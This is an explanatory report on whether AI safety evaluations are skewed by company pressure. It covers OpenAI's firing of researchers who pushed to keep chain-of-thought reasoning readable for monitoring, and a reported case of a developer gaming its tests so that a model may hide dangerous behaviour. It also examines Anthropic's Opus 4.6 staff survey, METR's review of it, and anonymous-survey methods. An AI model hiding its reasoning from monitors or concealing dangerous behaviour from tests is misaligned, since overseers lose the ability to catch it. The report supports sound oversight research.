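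OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that no executive answered the specific fear about profit.

The staff were making a prediction. It is evidence that they distrusted their leaders, which could affect how freely they report bad news, but not that the leaders had already overruled them. The timing makes their fear a little more credible. Anthropic had listed on the stock market five days earlier, and its employees could not yet sell most of their shares, so any who spoke to Axios risked their own money. But Axios doesn't say how many of its sources worked at Anthropic, and some worked at neither company.

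### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI used to make departing employees promise in writing not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, whistleblowers asked the US securities regulator to investigate. OpenAI has since withdrawn the policy, according to The Information, and has published rules for handling whistleblowers' complaints. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity when he left so that he could criticise the company freely.

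Because the agreements covered what people said after leaving, they couldn't directly change a test result, but they could keep a biased one hidden. An evaluator who had seen a colleague explain away a high score would have had to give up her shares to say so publicly after leaving. The agreements are also one reason to expect few public complaints from OpenAI staff who left before mid-2024, whatever happened there.

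### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. They had argued inside the company that AI developers should preserve the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so that people can read it to catch misbehaviour. Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for the non-profit testing organisation METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

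The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, a news site published details of a new technique in OpenAI's model Astra. To find the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff called three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leak had gone through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who was helping METR. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to the site.

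The three have described, on X and to the Journal, the reasons OpenAI gave them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets, and OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
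| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote on X that the company had punished all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

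OpenAI rejects this. In a statement of 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said its investigation found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own letter. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said that, in Wang's case, the company had no problem with the access itself. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and gave NPR an internal memo saying that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising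 concerns.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's track record. Their belief is evidence of OpenAI's reputation more than of what happened in these dismissals.

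OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, but it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

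Two episodes could suggest that OpenAI uses leak investigations against safety staff. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, because they work with outside testers and other companies' safety teams. A company that enforced its secrecy rules evenly would therefore still catch them more often. The press also rarely reports it when a company fires a salesperson for a leak.

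Neither side says that OpenAI dismissed anyone over a test result. The dismissals matter here mainly because of what other evaluators may conclude from them. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak and Wang both have an interest in saying this, and no current employee has confirmed it by name, though employees who were afraid wouldn't do so. In the earlier calculation, fear of dismissal would increase *G*, the gain from shading, because a softer report would also protect the evaluator's job.

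A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him illegally for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). This is one party's account, but the case could reveal documents that reporters seldom see.

### Has anyone changed a result?

The closest thing to a direct allegation dates from March 2024 and appears in a report that the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One source, who according to the report had "direct knowledge" of a developer's practices, believed that the developer was gaming its evaluations. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, explains that a developer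 that knows the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them, which may teach the model to hide a dangerous behaviour without removing it.

The report names neither the source nor the developer, so no company could give a specific reply, and the four that Perrigo contacted did not immediately respond. The allegation also concerns how a developer trained its model, so an evaluator could have run the test properly and reported the score honestly without knowing that the training had made the test useless. Nothing suggests that a particular person gained from the alleged conduct.

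Two cases in AIWI's collection involve research results, but neither is about a safety evaluation. Anonymous engineers at Meta said in 2025 that the company had submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4 to benchmarks, different from the one it released publicly. In December 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, one of the researchers who left OpenAI, wrote that his team had felt a tension between doing rigorous work and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

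If Cunningham's description is accurate, OpenAI put pressure on a team of economists whose findings could embarrass it. Teams that test for dangerous capabilities could face the same pressure, although a safety framework obliges the company to run their tests, and economists have no such protection. OpenAI has also recently withheld safety findings. In October 2026 it let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, work inside the company to assess its safety systems, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. A company can have good reasons to protect its secrets, and METR did tell readers that something was missing.

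An investigator would need three things to prove that an evaluator had skewed a result for personal gain: the original finding, the version the evaluator reported, and some evidence that a reward explained the difference. Messages or drafts might be enough. None of the reports contains even the first two. They do describe several pressures that might lead an evaluator to skew a result, such as a fixed launch date or a reply from management that the tests must keep moving.

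### Why developers leave results out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues studied evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental costs and similar effects, and also asked people who build and evaluate AI models why so many results are never published. They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on a scale from 0 for no information to 3 for a detailed account. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

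That comparison somewhat favors outside evaluators. The team found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so those evaluations had usually measured something, but it scored developers' reports even on subjects they never mentioned. The trend over time is more informative. Developers reported much less about environmental costs after the third quarter of 2023 than before it. They had reported these costs before, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the decline.

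The team interviewed ten people in September and October 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The interviewers asked what motivated evaluations and what prevented people from publishing them, giving examples such as lack of time, legal risk and harm to the company's reputation. They could also ask whether the interviewee's organisation had run evaluations it never reported, and why.

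Several answers described a choice to say less:

- One company employee said that evaluations often happened only if they helped a product sell, affected business figures or were a legal requirement.
- The same person said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.
- Another said that companies avoided reporting on the environment because they didn't want to look bad.
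- A university researcher said that companies concentrated on toxic content because it was already on their list of risks to their reputation.

Other interviewees gave less suspicious reasons. An evaluator at a company said that good tests didn't exist for most of these subjects, and a non-profit employee said there were too few researchers to do the work. Interviewees thought regulation, shared standards and better tools would encourage reporting.

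These interviews support the idea that developers consider their reputation when choosing what to publish. They are weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, which Reuel and colleagues left out of the study. The interviewees were the researchers' contacts, or contacts of those contacts, and only five worked at companies. The interview guide contained no question about the interviewee's own shares, pay or promotion, so the study can't be used to determine whether personal rewards affected anyone's reporting.

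### Who talks to reporters

AIWI tracked 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as related to AI safety. On its list, seven of these concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, but its own summary, *Case Studies*, gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI. The category is broad enough to include OpenAI's slow progress in building data centres, and only the story about shorter testing times deals directly with how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities.

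AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for comment, so its summaries mostly lack the companies' side. No case on the list concerns Google, but we can't conclude that Google's evaluators face less pressure. They may have better internal channels for raising concerns, be more afraid to speak out, or know fewer journalists. We also can't add up the sources from different stories, since the same few people may have spoken to several reporters.

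Of the six whistleblowers in the collection who are known by name, most first raised the problem inside the company and went to outsiders after that failed. This suggests that problems a manager fixes at the first complaint rarely become news. Contented employees also have little reason to call a reporter. Both effects make companies look worse than they are, although discontent at AI companies isn't confined to a handful of people. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading developers signed a letter asking for slower development. Wang guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at these companies.

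Other kinds of selection make companies look better. Some potential sources stay silent because they fear being caught. In February 2026 a single anonymous source said that OpenAI's security staff had given a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents to help find out who had leaked information to the press. If such tools work, the number of stories could fall while the pressure stays the same. Shading also goes unreported when nobody notices it, including the evaluator who does it.

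We can learn little from the number of news stories, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in one year safety staff at AI companies raise 1,000 objections, and executives accept 900 and overrule 100. Evaluators also quietly slant 100 results. If staff talk to a reporter about one in 20 of the overruled objections, the public reads five stories about overruled warnings and none about slanted results. The public would read the same five stories if executives had accepted 9,900 objections instead of 900, or if nobody had slanted any results.

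## Can a company rule out a dangerous capability by asking its own staff?

In one case, the public can see both an evaluation's original result and what the company later reported. In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and five said it probably could or already did. Anthropic then contacted those five and later reported that none of the 16 believed the model met that threshold.

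Nothing public suggests that a reward explains the change, and METR, which reviewed the survey, saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to rule out the capability, so it matters how much such a survey can establish.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The survey concerned AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. A company whose model crossed it might speed up AI research so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk could not keep up. Anthropic had built tests meant to show that a model was below the threshold if it failed them, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the capability and turned to its staff.

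Asking staff is useful because people who had tried the model on their own work could notice weaknesses that no test measured. Most of the tests involved short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher's job includes weeks of loosely defined work. Respondents said that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan when it received new information, and lost track of large bodies of code. Several thought it had enough raw power for the job, and that with some human help it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day. These comments are more informative than another high score on a test that is too easy for the model.

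Anthropic also changed whom it asked. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It acknowledged that people without much experience of a model can't judge it well. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), some of the respondents' experience was also with earlier versions of Opus 4.6. The new sample gave lower estimates of productivity gains than the earlier surveys, and probably also made a reassuring answer to the main question more likely. The change was reasonable, but like the choice of scaffold or scoring rule, it could affect the result without anyone reporting a false number.

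Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would stop it from ruling out the capability. It broadly expected that a model above the threshold would get many positive answers, from most or all parts of the company. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wondered how many would have been enough, and whether the number was more than one. Without a set number, the company could have treated five positive answers out of 16 as either many or few.

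### How five became none

Survey respondents said whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area. Answering yes meant they put the probability above 50%.

| First answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

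Several of the five people who gave positive answers had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. For example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or estimated that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

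thezvi asked whether this might amount to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. The innocent explanation is also plausible. Someone who doubts that a model can manage a week's work shouldn't be saying that it can replace a researcher, and a careful interviewer would ask what they meant.

But Anthropic checked only the answers that implied danger. If all five people misunderstood the question or changed their minds, the question was probably confusing, and some of the other 11 might have changed their answers too. An employee who took "entry-level researcher" to mean the best junior colleague she had ever had would have answered "unlikely", and nobody would have asked her about it. Contacting only the five could reduce the number of positive answers but never increase it. This would bias the count even if the person asking had no preference about the result. We would also expect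 motivated reasoning to lead to this kind of one-sided checking.

Outsiders know about the five initial answers because Anthropic published them in the system card. The table of evidence in its Risk Report later that month gave only the final result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Someone who read only that report would have thought the staff had agreed from the start.

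### What METR objected to

METR began an official review of this part of the Risk Report in March 2026 and published it on 8 May. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts its objections by severity. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain, and minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. METR found no issue severe enough to make it reject that conclusion.

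| METR's objection to the survey | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "under 50%" | Significant |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Anthropic contacted only the staff whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
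| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The Risk Report omitted that the question assumed only "modest" scaffolding improvements | Minor |

The first objection is probably the most damaging. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as someone who thought there was a 49% chance. Anthropic wanted to show that the risk was very low, but it couldn't have learned whether its staff thought so, even from a unanimous survey.

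The survey's wording matters because people may adjust their answers to what they think the sponsor wants, which is known as a demand effect. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is the next level of safeguards above the one Anthropic was using. The survey opened with a statement in bold that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether the model needed ASL-4. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object in principle to telling people what a survey is for, but thought that the title and opening could make reassuring answers somewhat more likely, and that the table's heading might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

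The participant who gave no direct answer was one of the five. Anthropic told METR that this person had never directly said that the model fell short, but "was clearly answering something different". METR didn't accept this as grounds for recording a negative answer. It suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered the question and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. When METR (2026) announced the review, Anthropic had not yet corrected the public report, though METR expected it to. METR also published a second version of the review that assumed the correction and dropped this objection, but recommended reading the original.

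METR also had two objections to how Anthropic used the survey. First, AI could speed up research enough to be dangerous without fully replacing anyone, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Every respondent could therefore have been right to answer "unlikely" even if the model was dangerous in this way. Second, Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it.

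METR said that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey, but that it had no reason to expect the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone. It also said it had received only summaries of the follow-ups.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Its reasons were mostly its own tests of the model and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but insufficient. If METR had had only the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. (Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.)

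### What 16 answers can and can't show

Suppose the 16 respondents were a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, and a share *q* of all those staff would give a positive answer. The chance that none of the 16 would give one is (1 − *q*)¹⁶, which is 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. So even if we accept the result of 0 out of 16, up to about one in six technical employees might have thought the model could do the job. If we count the person who never directly answered as positive, the upper limit rises to about 26%.

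Five of the 16 initial answers were positive, a share of 31% with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 59%. These calculations make the survey look more reliable than it is, because Anthropic chose the participants deliberately and some of them may have discussed the model with each other.

These percentages estimate how many employees would choose a particular answer, not the probability that the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose everyone at the company thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher. All 16 respondents would choose "unlikely", and the share of positive answers would be zero. With 1,600 respondents, the upper limit on that share would fall to about 0.2%, but they would all still think the chance was 40%. METR recommended both a larger sample and more precise answer options, and this example suggests that the answer options matter more.

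thezvi thought that Anthropic had asked the wrong question altogether. If you think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold, he argued, you should already treat it as though it has, because the company is supposed to rule the capability out and not merely find it unlikely. He also doubted that the first model to cross the threshold would get many answers above 50%. Anthropic expected that it would. This disagreement matters a lot, because the survey is only useful if staff would have answered differently about a model that really had crossed the threshold.

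An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the follow-up. Suppose employees answer independently, each with a 60% chance of giving a positive answer if the model has crossed the threshold and a 10% chance if it hasn't. Five positive and 11 negative answers are then (0.6/0.1)⁵ × (0.4/0.9)¹¹, or about 1.04, times as likely if the model has crossed as if it hasn't. Someone who initially thought both were equally likely would now put the chance that it had crossed at 51%, so they would have learned almost nothing from the survey.

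Sixteen negative answers would be far more informative. They are (0.4/0.9)¹⁶ times as likely for a model that has crossed the threshold as for one that hasn't, or about one in 430,000. That figure is much too extreme for a real survey, because colleagues share information and an employer and will often make the same mistakes. But with these numbers, nearly all the evidence for the rule-out comes from conversations with the five people who changed their answers. If they did so because they finally understood the question, the new answers are better evidence than the old ones. If they would have changed their answers whatever the model could do, the result of 0 out of 16 adds nothing to the first answers.

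### Pressure or poor judgement?

People can also misjudge AI when they have nothing to gain from doing so. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But the developers were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done.

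METR doubted that Anthropic's respondents were well calibrated, citing its experience with such trials. People are well calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 made them anywhere from 30% to 700% more productive. Different jobs probably explain some of that range, but it also suggests that people were guessing in different ways.

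The developers in the trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and the risk would be lower than their answers suggested. Wanting to launch the model on time would instead bias them toward saying that it could not.

However, METR also suspected a misjudgement that would make a model look less capable than it is. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better elicitation. thezvi hoped that everyone who gave an opinion knew about the experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's best score on the kernel test. We can't tell from the survey which of these errors was larger, or whether either was larger than the effect of incentives.

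The incentive to answer "unlikely" may also have been weaker than it looks, because a positive result would have changed little, at least on paper. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold required both a level of security that the company already had and a written argument that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already decided to prepare a report meeting the second requirement, so that it wouldn't have to rely on subjective judgements of capability to comply with its policy.

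The respondents may not have seen it that way. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, which could easily suggest expensive new safeguards or a delay. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development temporarily. Many employees owned shares, so one who agreed with Barnett would have had a lot of money at stake. But everyone saw the same title, so there is no comparison group to show how people would have answered if they had thought less was at stake.

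METR, the outside organisation that knew most about the survey, classed the selective follow-up and suggestive wording as minor issues, and the vague answer options and respondents' doubtful calibration as significant ones. So it was more worried about how well the survey measured opinion than about pressure on the people who took it. Better measurement would help with both problems, because an employee who has to write down a percentage finds it harder to hide a doubt from herself or her employer.

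### What changed by August 2026

METR advised Anthropic to offer survey respondents an answer such as "under 1%", or to let them write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a clear description of how long each participant had used the model and with what access. Readers can look for these changes in later system cards that rely on staff surveys. METR also suggested measures that depend less on opinion, such as how efficient the company's algorithms are becoming and how much it spends on the inputs to AI research.

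Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, covering events up to 15 July. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. The company also reported signs that its models were improving faster at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

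Asking how much faster research is moving addresses METR's concern about acceleration more directly than asking whether a model could replace one junior employee, but the answer depends heavily on how the company measures speed. In the February survey, the median respondent estimated a productivity gain of 100%. If Anthropic had taken those estimates at face value, it would have concluded that at least half of the respondents were already working at double speed, six months before it said that its research as a whole had not doubled in speed.

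Employees' estimates of their own speedup can be accurate even if the whole project speeds up by less, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Or the employees may have overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did. A company that relies on these estimates has to decide which explanation to believe, and can choose the one that suits it.

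Outsiders may also find it harder to check the next claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. METR could agree with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 because the public had used that model for months and METR had tested it. In August, Anthropic described a stronger model, Model 2, which employees were using heavily but the company did not plan to release. Axios reports that it brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. If a company asks its staff to rule out a capability in an unreleased model, outsiders won't have evidence from public use to show whether the staff were right.

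Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not done so for the August edition and thought it should at least do so for the next one. The error in the February count was discovered when Anthropic answered METR's questions, and nobody could have found it from the published documents alone.

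## How can surveys get candid answers from people who fear being identified?

When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it knew who gave each answer and followed up with the five people whose answers implied danger. Nothing suggests that this harmed them. But if a company asked its evaluators in the same way whether they had softened a safety finding under pressure, anyone who had would have a good reason to answer no.

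Survey researchers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly for questions about behavior such as tax evasion, drug use and cheating. Some of their methods hide each person's answer even from the people running the survey, who can still estimate how common the behavior is among respondents. But these methods need large samples, and AI developers probably employ few evaluators. In studies where researchers knew the true answers, the methods also performed worse than they should in theory.

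### Why evaluators are hard to survey

A survey can identify people without asking for their names. Suppose 300 evaluators work at the leading developers, 60 of them at one company. Twelve of those 60 test for biological risks, and two of the twelve joined in the past year. Three ordinary background questions, about employer, field and length of service, could narrow an answer down to one of two people. Researchers can drop these questions, but then they can't compare companies or find out whether people with more company shares answer differently.

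Evaluators may also think that answering would break a confidentiality agreement. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Sayidali and colleagues write that Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreement. They also describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Telling respondents that retaliation is illegal may therefore not reassure them much.

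Respondents also know that their answers could affect the whole industry. An evaluator who owns a lot of shares may be tempted to understate problems to avoid bad press, while one who wants stricter laws may be tempted to exaggerate them. Anonymity doesn't remove either motive, and it makes lying less risky.

### Fear, embarrassment and refusal

An evaluator who softened a finding may ignore a survey invitation, or she may respond but deny what she did. She may deny it because she fears that her employer will trace the answer to her. Even if she trusts the survey completely, she may deny it because she is ashamed or wants her team to look good. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these two motives for denial and notes that techniques for hiding answers are meant to address the fear of being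 identified.

Embarrassment probably depends on who asks and how. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study that asked university alumni about poor grades and checked their answers against the university's records. Alumni most often falsely denied poor grades when an interviewer telephoned, but false denials were also common in automated calls and online forms.

Neutral wording might help too. It is easier to answer yes to "In the past year, did you take a result out of a summary after a colleague objected to it?" than to admit to "softening" results. The neutral question could also pick up some motivated reasoning, since an evaluator who sincerely believes she has never softened anything may still remember removing a result. But she may have been right to remove it, so researchers would need to ask follow-up questions before counting a yes as softening.

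Refusals to take part can distort a survey's result even if everyone who answers is honest. Suppose researchers invite 500 evaluators, of whom 100 have softened a finding. If 20% of those 100 reply but only 5% of the other 400 do, the researchers receive 20 replies from each group and conclude that half of all evaluators have softened findings. If fear reverses the response rates, they receive five replies from the first group and 80 from the second, and the estimate falls to 6%. The true rate is 20% in both cases. Hiding people's answers reduces this distortion only if it persuades more of them to take part.

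### Asking directly on an anonymous form

The simplest approach is to ask the question on a form that doesn't record names. If 100 evaluators answer honestly and the true rate is 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±8 points.

This margin covers only chance differences in who is sampled. If half of those who softened a finding deny it, the estimate will be around 10%, with a margin of about ±6 points. The survey will look more precise than before, but the true figure will be outside the range.

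### Warner's randomised response

In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed letting chance decide which question each person answers. *Do they really wash their hands?*, a study of hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, explains the method with a spinner and two opposite questions about cheating in exams. An ordinary pack of cards works as well. The evaluator draws a card where nobody can see it:

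- If it is a spade, club or diamond, she answers "Have you softened a safety finding under pressure?"
- If it is a heart, she answers "Have you never softened a safety finding under pressure?"

The respondent reports only "yes" or "no", without revealing the card. A "yes" could come from someone who softened a finding or from someone who never did but drew a heart.

Researchers can still estimate the rate for the group because they know the odds. Let *p* be the chance of the first question, here 0.75, and π the share of people who have softened a finding. The expected share of "yes" answers is

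λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

which we can rearrange to estimate π from the observed share of "yes" answers:

π = (λ + *p* − 1)/(2*p* − 1)

If 35 out of 100 people say yes, the estimate is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5, or 20%. Its variance is λ(1 − λ)/[*n*(2*p* − 1)²], where *n* is the number of respondents. With 100 respondents, the standard error is 9.5 points and the margin of error is about ±19 points, more than twice the margin for the direct question.

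The protection is also incomplete. In this example, 15 of the 35 people who say yes have softened a finding, so an employer who learned that a particular evaluator had said yes could raise his estimate of the chance that she did it from 20% to 43%. He couldn't prove anything, but he may not need proof to pass her over for promotion. Researchers can protect people better by bringing *p* closer to one half, at a price:

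| Chance of the first question | Chance that someone who says yes has softened a finding | Margin with 100 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 100% | ±8 points |
| 90% | 69% | ±11 points |
| 75% | 43% | ±19 points |
| 60% | 27% | ±49 points |

Reaching everyone in a small population doesn't solve this. If only 100 evaluators existed and all of them answered the direct question honestly, there would be no sampling error. With Warner's method and the 75% card, the margin of error would still be about ±17 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the cards.

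### The crosswise model

Many people find it odd to answer a question chosen by a card. The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang introduced in 2008, gets rid of the card. The evaluator reads two statements:

- A: I have softened a safety finding under pressure.
- B: My mother was born in October, November or December.

The respondent then reports either that both or neither of statements A and B are true, or that exactly one is. About a quarter of people can truthfully agree with B. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of respondents choose "both or neither". If π is the share for whom A is true, then 0.25π + 0.75(1 − π) = 0.65, so π is 20%. The formula has the same form as Warner's, so the margin with 100 respondents is again about ±19 points.

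Unlike a direct question, the crosswise model offers no obviously safe answer, since either option is compatible with having softened a finding. But it protects evaluators only if B stays private. An investigator who sees an evaluator's answer and finds out her mother's birthday can work out whether she admitted to softening a finding. A fact that only the evaluator could connect to the survey would be safer. For a related technique, Höglinger and Jann asked people to think of an acquaintance and use the first digit of that person's house number, which is between 1 and 5 about 78% of the time.

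A bigger problem is that some people don't follow the instructions. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite estimates that between 12% and 30% of respondents in crosswise surveys answer more or less at random. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they inflate it most when the true rate is low. If nobody had softened a finding and 20% of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be 10%.

Their remedy is to add a second crosswise question about something whose true rate researchers already know, ideally zero. If the true rate is zero but the estimate is 10%, about 20% of people must be answering at random. An estimate of 26% for the real question would then become (26 − 10)/0.8, or 20%. This works if people are equally careless with both questions. But with 100 respondents, the estimate from the second question would have a margin of error of about ±18 points, making it little use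 for correcting the first.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list are true for them. Researchers randomly divide evaluators into two groups. One sees four ordinary statements, such as "I have worked a weekend before a launch" and "I have presented a result to an executive". The other sees the same four plus "I have softened a safety finding under pressure". If the groups' average counts are 2.1 and 2.3, the difference of 0.2 implies that 20% of evaluators have softened a finding.

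This method is easy to understand and doesn't require a card or birthday. It works only if including the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four. It also fails to protect anyone who reports that all five statements are true, because that answer reveals that the fifth is true of them. Researchers can avoid most such cases by including, among the other four, a statement that is true of almost nobody.

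The main drawback is that the method needs a large sample. Chupilkin (2026) makes this point in *Hidden Topics* when explaining why the method suits AI models, which researchers can question as often as they like. With 50 evaluators in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2. The margin of error is about ±39 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with almost any rate from zero to 59%.

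### When the extra noise is worth it

The next table shows how many honest respondents each method needs to match the direct question's margin of ±8 points, if the true rate is 20%.

| Method | Margin with 100 respondents | Respondents needed for ±8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±8 points | about 100 |
| Warner (75% card) or crosswise | ±19 points | about 550 |
| List experiment | ±39 points | about 2,400 |

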